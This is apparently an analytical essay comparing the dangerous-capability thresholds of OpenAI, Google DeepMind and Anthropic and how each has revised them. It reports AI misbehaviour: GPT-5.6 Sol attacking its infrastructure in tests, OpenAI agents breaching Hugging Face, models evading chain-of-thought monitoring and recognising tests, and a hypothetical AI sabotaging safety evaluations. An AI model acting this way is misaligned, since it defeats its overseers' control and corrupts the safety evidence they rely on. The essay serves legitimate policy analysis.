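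The beta also had a column headed "Rationale for threshold". One reason given there was that high-value exploits are scarce and easy to use, so a model that supplied them would help attackers of many skill levels. Version 2 replaces this column with one for the associated risk, and some of the new column's text is almost unchanged from the old rationale.

The thresholds became easier to reach. In the 2023 beta, a critical model had to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", a standard that models may never meet. Version 2, from 2025, requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", though the explanation beside it still refers to exploits "for all software". At the high level, the beta required a model to exploit hardened targets or, if given a detailed strategy, to carry out a complete operation without human help. In version 2, reasonably hardened targets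 are enough.

By contrast, version 2 dropped the beta's restriction on autonomous replication. The beta assigned its highest risk level, critical, to a model that could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal human instruction, or copy itself out of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could not continue developing such a model unless safeguards lowered the risk. OpenAI explains that the threat models for autonomous replication are not yet mature enough for a Tracked Category. This is consistent with the new criteria, but OpenAI now makes no advance commitment about this danger.

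OpenAI had more concrete reasons for recategorising nuclear weapons. The expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain, and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. Meta gives a similar reason for keeping nuclear and radiological weapons off its main list, but emphasises materials more than secrecy.

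### Why persuasion left the framework

The beta defined persuasion by how effectively a model's writing or conversation changed beliefs and behaviour. At the high level, a model matched what OpenAI called a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. At the critical level, it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy.

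In 2025, OpenAI said it was removing the persuasion category because persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, which include its definition of severe harm, and because many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. The company said it would deal with these risks through the rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

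The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. He accepts that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but argues that no such response could cope with a model at the old critical level, and that OpenAI should not pass on the responsibility even for a model at the high level. He adds that a preparedness framework is meant to track dangers long before they become problems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the removal, but still expresses some concern about manipulation and deception.

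OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A stolen election might involve none of these, so the definition excludes much of the old high level for persuasion. It less clearly excludes the critical level, since someone who controlled a state could kill thousands of people. OpenAI could argue that a model able to give someone such control is implausible, or that nobody can measure the ability, but it made neither argument. Even if persuasion failed the criteria for those reasons, OpenAI had just created Research Categories for severe risks that fail them, and it put nuclear weapons there. It did not explain why it left persuasion out.

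### The cyber thresholds in use

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Its system card described the rating as a precaution. OpenAI later treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High too. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming model Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

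*Path to Astra* presents OpenAI's evidence for that conclusion. It restates the Critical threshold, which a model can meet in either of two ways, and reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text to do it. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

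Experts next directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it chained exploits to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded from the combined results that Astra was Critical.

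The evidence shows an exceptional ability, but it does not correspond exactly to the threshold. The threshold requires exploits in many critical systems, while the post gives details for one browser, one operating system and one JavaScript engine. The threshold also excludes human intervention, but OpenAI does not explain how much the experts contributed. OpenAI's summary of the threshold is looser than the original. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra works "without a person guiding each step", which would still allow a person to guide some steps.

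OpenAI chose the stricter level for Astra on incomplete evidence, as a cautious developer should, so these gaps matter less than they would if it had used them to give Astra a lower rating. The same evidence would have fallen far short of the first half of the threshold under the beta's wording, "all software projects".

*Path to Astra* also states the harm pathways more clearly than the framework does. OpenAI names two, one in which malicious people use the model to attack hardened systems and one in which the model itself takes unauthorised actions. The second applies during development as well as after release. OpenAI reports separate evidence on safeguards for each. In tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

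To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. It based the test on an incident in July, when OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected in 2025 to relying on such tests, because a model trying to defeat its safeguards could behave well during testing and act only rarely afterwards.

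OpenAI's response to the Critical rating is harder to reconcile with the framework. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and the table requires a halt in development until a Critical standard exists. Astra reached Critical under the unchanged 2025 text, which describes safeguards only for High models. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work. It then judged that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to the 2025 critique, this phrase would be an adequate standard for any dangerous ability and so gives almost no information about a particular one. If the security requirements that OpenAI described in its blog posts count as a Critical standard, the company complied with the rule by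 the time it confirmed the rating, but it does not claim in the posts that they do.

On 5 November, CNA reported that OpenAI had again rated a model Critical. The model, GPT-6 Cyber, was released to a small group of vetted customers. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. It also said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Firefox and Linux are only two targets, but these numbers are much closer to the scale the Critical threshold describes.

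### The promised rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November 2026. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, covers some of the same topics, including sandboxes during research, close monitoring of models in internal use and protections after release. But OpenAI presents the post as an explanation of how it manages risk, not as a new version of the framework. The April 2025 text therefore remains current, with its thresholds unchanged.

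### A limit on general capability

OpenAI has also proposed a different kind of threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first demonstration would concern whether people can reliably monitor the model.

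The proposed yardstick is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity averages how surprised the model is by the tokens that actually follow:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the correct one. A lower value means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's internal code. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rose from about 37 per cent at 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76.

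The threat model behind the proposal is loss of control. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They do not describe a scenario, the steps that would lead to one, or what would happen to people afterwards.

Pachocki describes part of the missing pathway. New abilities have appeared as perplexity fell, and nobody knew in advance which would appear at which value. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.70, and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well, because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. AI systems could begin to make fundamental advances in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, as early as 2027. Research on monitoring would probably not keep up,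 so a developer could then have a dangerous model without knowing what it could do.

This reasoning explains why a developer might want a limit before it has identified a particular harm. But the danger would not pass OpenAI's own test for a Tracked Category. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, so it can't closely track the potential for a specific harm. The proposal is more like a compute threshold, which can also work without a detailed threat model. One advantage over compute is that perplexity also reflects better training methods that get more from the same amount of compute.

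Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all the progress that reasoning models brought in that time.

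Companies also train and test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, and that Google DeepMind researchers warned that a low score does not prove accuracy. Pachocki suggests that developers could find transferable measures if they agreed to be transparent. His essay also gives no human score for comparison, although Altman and Brockman want the limits to be relative to people. Neither text gives a value at which development should first stop.

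## Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind states its thresholds as capabilities, as OpenAI does, but derives each one from a route to severe harm, which is closer to Meta's method. It calls these thresholds critical capability levels. A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, contains five. It was still the newest version that Google DeepMind listed on 23 September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

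### From a pathway to a level

Google first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. It then defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to lead to that harm. In the earlier invented fraud case, that set would contain only the ability to keep up a convincing deception for weeks, because the gangs can manage the other steps themselves.

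A minimal set of capabilities is better for ruling out danger than for establishing it. A model that lacks a necessary capability can't fill its role in the pathway to harm, but even a model that has them all may do no harm, because the pathway also requires people and materials. Google mostly uses its levels to rule out danger. It accepts the risk of a model that reaches no level because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to a severe scenario. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025), Google also acknowledged that it was unclear how far its levels would translate into real harm, a caveat that later versions omit.

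The reasoning fails if Google has overlooked a pathway. Readers of the framework cannot check whether it has, because Google mentions "reference scenarios" without describing them. Google also does not publish inclusion criteria, whereas Meta and OpenAI do. In its report on the Gemini 3 Pro model, Google says only that it focused on the high-risk fields that its internal experts judged "least remote".

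Google uses "early warning evaluations" to test how close a model is to a critical capability level. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each level, to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, required the warning to come before a model was within three months of fine-tuning, or a sixfold increase in effective compute, of the critical level. Effective compute combines computing power, data, model size and better algorithms in one measure. Google no longer publishes a figure for this margin.

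### What an entry contains

Each entry has a one-sentence definition, a recommended security level and a rationale. The security level indicates how well a developer should protect the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) against theft or tampering.

| | Cyber uplift level 1 | Harmful manipulation level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour through its interactions with people |
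| Actor | Not stated | Not stated |
| Target or setting | Not stated | "Identified high stakes contexts", which Google does not list |
| Baseline | A world without generative AI | A world without generative AI |
| Harm and scale | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Recommended security | Level 2+ | Level 2+ |

Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to the second level of a security scale by the research organisation RAND.

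Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. If a model changes only the probability, then:

additional expected harm = (probability with the model − probability without it) × size of the harm

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The additional expected harm is 20 deaths a year (0.002 × 10,000). The model may have reached the critical capability level if "severe scale" refers to the attack, but probably has not if it refers to the expected harm. Google does not explain which it means and, unlike OpenAI, gives no figure for severe harm.

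Google's earlier cyber entries were more specific. In version 1.0, a model reached one cyber level if it enabled an amateur to carry out sophisticated attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure. It reached another if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. In version 2.0, Google replaced the amateur with "fairly well-resourced threat actors", and the model had to cut the cost or resources of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, compared with using the AI technology and tools of 2024.

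Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) dropped the actor, the factor of ten and the examples of high-impact attacks. It also dropped the level for automated attacks on weak targets. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google sharpened its definitions to single out the threats that need the strictest governance. That could justify leaving out attacks on weak targets, but it doesn't explain why Google removed the factor of ten from a definition it meant to sharpen.

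Changing the baseline made the cyber level easier to reach, because the help that AI models already gave in 2024 now counts towards it. A fixed baseline also guards against a gradual build-up of risk. However, Google considers the current market when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse level. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI in its comparable exception, Google does not promise to announce such a decision or to stay more protective than its competitors.

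### How the scheme changed

Google has reorganised its levels in every new version.

| Version | Organising scheme | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine-learning research | Seven critical |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Misuse (CBRN, cyber, machine-learning research); deceptive alignment | Five critical for misuse, two for deceptive alignment |
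| 3.0, September 2025 | Misuse (CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation); machine-learning research; misalignment | Five critical, plus two "illustrative" ones for misalignment |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Misuse (as in 3.0); machine-learning research and misalignment combined | Five critical, two tracked |

Version 1.0 grouped threats by field of ability. *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk by a DeepMind researcher, says the version covers seven threat models that are particularly likely and particularly tractable. The talk also mentions election interference by states, which none of the seven covered. Each level had a rationale explaining why the ability was dangerous, and several identified who might use it. Google framed even autonomy as misuse. The autonomy level applied to a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware, and Google worried that well-equipped bad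 actors would support such a model.

In version 2.0, Google divided threats into misuse, where people use the model to do damage, and deceptive alignment, where the AI system itself deliberately undermines human control. Google removed the autonomy level because it thought the new deceptive alignment category covered most of the advanced risk. But the deceptive alignment levels describe different abilities, such as evading oversight, so self-replication has had no level of its own since. Google also rewrote the rationales. They now mainly justified the recommended security levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) put first in its list of key updates, and gave less detail about the attacks Google had in mind.

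Version 3.0 of the framework moved machine-learning research out of the misuse category. Flynn and colleagues explain that models able to speed up AI research also pose misalignment risks, partly because developers will probably use them in their own work. The threat model therefore no longer depends on a malicious person. Version 3.0 also added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework.

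Google's commitment to pause weakened over successive versions of its framework. In version 1.0, if a model reached the warning stage before safeguards were ready, Google would put deployment or development on hold or adopt additional protocols. In version 2.0, Google said a response plan "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention a hold. They still require an internal review before Google releases a model that has reached a critical capability level, and they make adequate security a condition of further development.

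### Tracked capability levels

Version 3.1 introduced two tracked capability levels for harm that is "significant but not severe", one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. Google has set none for cyberattacks or manipulation, but may add more as its threat modelling develops.

Tracked levels and alert thresholds both lie below critical levels, so they are easy to confuse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes them. An alert threshold indicates that a critical level may be near, while a tracked level marks a danger that needs its own response even if the model's capabilities never advance further.

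That response is lighter than the one for a critical level. Google still has to assess the remaining risk and approve it before an external release, but it does not have to write a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It also recommends no particular security level for a model that has reached only a tracked level.

In the weapons entries, the critical and tracked levels differ little on paper. Both concern uplift to actors with low to medium resources. The critical level requires additional expected harm at severe scale, while the tracked level requires a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. The GovAI reviewer welcomes the earlier trigger but objects that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. Outsiders cannot tell which level would cover a chemical attack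 that killed 50 people, or one that killed 500. The same test result could therefore put a model at either level, depending on the size of the attack that Google's experts assume.

### Harmful manipulation

A model reaches the manipulation level if it can change people's beliefs and behaviour enough in high-stakes settings that severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The change has to happen during interactions with the model, and Google DeepMind (2026) says the level concerns "direct human-AI interactions". The level could therefore cover a chatbot that talks someone into a ruinous decision, but apparently not a model that writes a thousand false news articles for other people to read.

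Flynn and colleagues present the level as a way to apply Google's research on the mechanisms of AI manipulation. The Gemini 3 Pro report lists economic, physical, psychological and societal harms, including the degradation of democracy. This list is much broader than OpenAI's definition of harm, which covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage.

It is difficult to link a conversation with a model to severe harm. Testers can measure whether people give different answers or make different choices after talking to the model. For severe harm to follow, the change must also last, people must act on it outside the test, and enough of them must act in ways that together cause large-scale damage.

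Suppose a model talks to a million voters in a two-candidate election and persuades 2 per cent of them to switch from the leading candidate to the other. That moves 20,000 votes and changes the margin by 40,000. The winner changes if the original margin was 30,000 but not if it was 300,000, although the model's ability is the same in both cases. Even if the winner changes, someone still has to explain how that leads to severe harm. It is also difficult to say what would have happened without the model, because campaigners, friends and newspapers are trying to persuade the same voters.

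Limiting the level to "identified high stakes contexts" is a sensible way to reduce the problem, because in some settings a changed belief leads more directly to harm. Persuading a patient to stop taking essential medicine, for example, can cause harm in fewer steps than changing a voter's opinion. But the framework doesn't name the contexts, so the limit does little to help outside readers. Google also doesn't define "manipulative", so a tester couldn't tell from the entry alone how to treat a model that persuades people with accurate arguments.

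Google acknowledges that research on severe manipulation risk is at an early stage, and calls the level exploratory. It would still have to write a safety case and review the remaining risk before releasing a model that reached the level. Google argues against costlier security on the grounds that these harms develop more slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI also pointed to society's role when it removed persuasion, but Google keeps a threshold and uses social defences to justify weaker security.

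A slow, partly reversible harm would probably not meet Meta's and OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Google includes it anyway, and so has made a commitment that it may not be able to measure well. That seems better than waiting for a complete pathway, as long as Google publishes enough about its tests for others to judge where it sets the threshold.

### Misalignment

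The misalignment entries first appeared in version 2.0 as two levels of "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out steps towards a goal. At level 1, a model has enough situational awareness to discover and use details of its setting, and enough stealth to get round basic oversight. Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, such a model would significantly undermine human control. At level 2, Google cannot rule this out even while it monitors the model's outputs, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering).

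This wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a model reaches the level once Google can no longer rule out that it would resist control. The entries do not, however, describe what the model would do after a loss of control or who would be hurt. Meta's loss-of-control outcomes stop at a similar point, but Meta explains why.

Google made these entries more tentative between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, it took no position on how likely deceptive alignment was, but called automated monitoring of the chain of thought "an effective mitigation" and outlined how to test it. In version 3.0, it called monitoring "one possible mitigation", described the whole section as illustrative only, and exempted the section from the rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

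Version 3.1 brought misalignment under those rules. Google turned level 1 into the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, with almost the same definition. Google promises to periodically assess the risks of any model that reaches this level, including the risks of high-risk internal uses such as building security infrastructure. If the risk of internal use is unacceptable, Google has to add safeguards. The entry is no longer just an illustration, but Google still expects its framework to evolve substantially. The GovAI reviewer calls the definition "notably vague" and cannot tell which tests would show that a model had reached the level.

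The new arrangement also places a model that could significantly undermine human control at only a tracked level, which is for harm that is not severe. Google does not defend this judgement. It says misalignment may become severe at the higher levels for machine-learning research, but a stealthy model that was exceptionally good at hacking and mediocre at AI research would not reach those levels. Such a model might reach the critical cyber level, but Google defines that level as misuse by people. OpenAI's cybersecurity entry, by contrast, includes a model that escapes its own controls.

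### The levels in the 2026 Gemini reports

According to Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted by ConductAtlas, the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro. Like its predecessor, it reached the alert threshold, but Google judged that it did not provide the uplift required for the critical level.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against both critical and tracked levels. It has a threat-model section for each field, so Google's model reports now contain some of the reasoning that Google leaves out of the framework. The manipulation section takes up about one page and is followed by about eleven pages assessing whether Argon had reached the critical level. The same assessment for cyber takes up about two pages. The report also groups misalignment and machine-learning research under "Loss of Control", a term that version 3.1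 does not use for either.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi reports that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached various thresholds. He found the 217-page report frustrating because he often could not tell what its scores meant. He also reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, and that it can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a reason to, although its performance on hard tasks suffers.

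That last result is relevant to instrumental reasoning level 2, the level that Google deleted in April. It was meant for a model that could undermine human control while people were monitoring its reasoning. Argon performed worse under such monitoring, which is a reason to doubt that it would have qualified. Google can still consider the problem in its periodic risk assessments, but it no longer has a threshold for when monitoring stops being enough.

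## Anthropic's thresholds from safety levels to risk reports

Anthropic has a full threshold for sabotage by an AI system, whereas Google puts a stealthy model at a tracked level. Unlike Meta, OpenAI and Google, Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic added the sabotage threshold in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The rewrite also removed the policy's entry on cyber operations and changed what Anthropic promises to do when a model crosses a threshold.

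### Safety levels in the first version

Anthropic (2026) describes the first version, from September 2023, as a set of if-then commitments. If a model gained a certain ability, such as biological knowledge that could help someone create a dangerous weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

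At first, "ASL" referred to both models and safeguards, so readers could not tell from a model's level which of its abilities caused concern. In version 2.0, Anthropic limited the term to safeguards so that it could match them to specific capabilities.

The first version also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between current models and a dangerous level. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this margin and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Version 2.0 called for informal estimates instead.

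### Named thresholds in version 2

Version 2.0, from October 2024, had two capability thresholds, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for AI research. The announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, describes the danger behind the AI research threshold: AI development could outpace the company's ability to deal with new risks. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the definitions, which already measured weapons uplift against the online resources available in 2023. Version 2.1, from March 2025, added a second weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two.

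| Threshold in versions 2.1 and 2.2 | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | ASL-4 expected, but not yet defined |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
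| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security |

The number in a threshold's name did not always match the ASL number of the safeguards it required. AI R&D-4, for example, required only ASL-3 security. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

Anthropic justified CBRN-3 briefly, saying that the ability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage and that it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. It was less open about how it had chosen its list of dangers. It named its sources, which included commissioned research, expert forecasters and talks with other companies, but not the criteria a danger had to meet. It left persuasion out because it did not think the ability was well enough understood, which is a different reason from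 OpenAI's.

Version 2.2, from May 2025, changed only a footnote, but the explanation for the change is one of the clearest accounts of a threat model in the series. The ASL-3 security standard already excluded threats from highly sophisticated employees working under a state's control. Anthropic now excluded threats from all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It reasoned that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any subject, is more likely to cause this than a theft. It reasoned that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally comes from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require stealing the model.

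This is how a threat model should determine safeguards, but the first argument has a weakness. A thief who posted a stolen model online would also give many people access without safeguards, so Anthropic's case depends on theft being unlikely. Its only support for this is that few employees could steal a model. The timing also invites suspicion, because the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into use and had to meet it.

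### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic gives three reasons for version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The first is that the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

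In these cases, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, and uncertain evidence was not persuasive. Its second reason was that politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Its third was that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for a single company to put in place. Anthropic cites RAND, which describes SL5, the top security level in RAND's scheme, as "currently not possible".

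The policy also argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic therefore divided its policy into what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls too rigid, so the recommendations no longer prescribe a safety level for each threshold. Instead, a developer should make a strong argument that certain people or AI systems will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic now uses "ASL" only for safeguards that already exist.

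The table gives the four thresholds as they stand in version 3.4, from July 2026.

| Threshold | Harm | Anthropic's own plan | Who or what the recommended argument covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training cause catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Individuals and relatively small teams |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team causes an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses of the model; identify the most worrying pathways and advise policymakers | Well-resourced, well-staffed groups |
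| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Sabotage by an AI system makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them | AI systems |
| Automated research in key fields, including AI itself | Rapid progress threatens international security or upsets the global balance of power | Pursue stated security and monitoring goals; publish the results with outside review | Users backed by leading states, company insiders and AI systems |

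The strength of the recommended safeguards now depends largely on the threat actor. When the threat actors are individuals or small teams, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. When they are well-resourced groups, it recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model. At the last threshold, the controls should restrict even the company's chief executive.

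This links threat to safeguard more clearly than a numbered level could. However, someone has to judge whether an argument is strong, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide, but until they do, each developer judges its own argument. Anthropic's periodic risk reports must state the criteria it uses to select threat models, which earlier versions of the policy did not give.

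### Sabotage by the AI system

The sabotage threshold involves no human attacker and depends partly on how people use the AI system. A system meets the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage with grave consequences. The first two conditions describe the company's decisions rather than the model's abilities, so a developer could cross the threshold by giving an existing model more access.

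Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a system could influence how its successors are trained and deployed, or tamper with the evidence about their safety. Later, it could also arise in governments. For example, an AI system might help write the safety tests for the next model and leave out the one that would have revealed a serious flaw. If nobody notices, the company releases that model on the basis of false evidence, which makes a catastrophe more likely even though no one has been hurt yet.

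Anthropic defines the harm this way, as sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". It doesn't say how large an increase is substantial, or how the catastrophe would follow, but it does say that "irreversible" would generally mean unnoticed. Testers can therefore examine whether a model could cause damage without anyone detecting it. The wording of Meta's two loss-of-control outcomes includes no such condition.

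The entry developed from the AI research thresholds. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published the report on Opus 4.6 the same day.

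Version 3.0 then separated sabotage from research ability. This was an improvement because a system with wide access might do serious damage long before it could replace a junior researcher. The old threshold would not have covered such a system, but the new one requires only moderate abilities.

The required response became weaker, however. Anthropic had promised a written case at AI R&D-4 that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It commits only to describing its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk at the sabotage threshold. Anthropic now recommends that the industry argue that such systems will not carry out sabotage. It expects to do this itself but does not guarantee it, because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

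The argument can be simple at first and rest mainly on what models are unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to combine several kinds of evidence:

- internal restrictions and code review that limit a model's opportunities for sabotage;
- tests showing that models cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed;
- monitoring of how people and models behave inside the company;
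- evidence that models have no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage their users.

In version 3.0, the entry was titled "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". Anthropic later renamed it "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", probably in version 3.3, which made some minor terminology changes. The definition stayed the same and is broader than the new title, because it covers systems that someone deliberately directed towards sabotage as well as those that developed the goal by accident. A system that followed a malicious employee's instructions would fit the definition, although most people would not call it misaligned.

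### Cyber misuse

Version 2.2 had no cyber threshold, but it listed cyber operations as a capability under "ongoing assessment". Anthropic defined cyber operations as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Its examples were discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and running large network intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models before or after release, and consider limiting access to models with advanced cyber abilities.

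Anthropic explained that it did not yet know where to set the threshold or which safeguards to require. It said stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary by the time models had these abilities, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. It argued the reverse about weapons, where it saw no reason to expect defences to keep up. The distinction is reasonable, since a model that finds a software flaw can help the software's maker fix it. But defenders have to install the fix before an attacker uses the flaw, and Anthropic did not discuss how often they would.

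The stated aim of the assessment was to set a cyber threshold and safeguards in a future version. Anthropic instead removed the entry in version 3.0 without explaining why. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have decided that such attacks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. This would fit Anthropic's very high standard for a catastrophe, but it is a guess. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons in version 3.0 without explanation, whereas OpenAI and Meta published their reasons for giving these weapons a lower status.

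None of the later versions has restored the cyber entry. The current policy could still cover a cyberattack indirectly in several ways:

- Its list of threat models is a minimum, so Anthropic can discuss cyber risks in a risk report whenever it chooses.
- The sabotage entry could apply to an AI system that hacks the company that built it.
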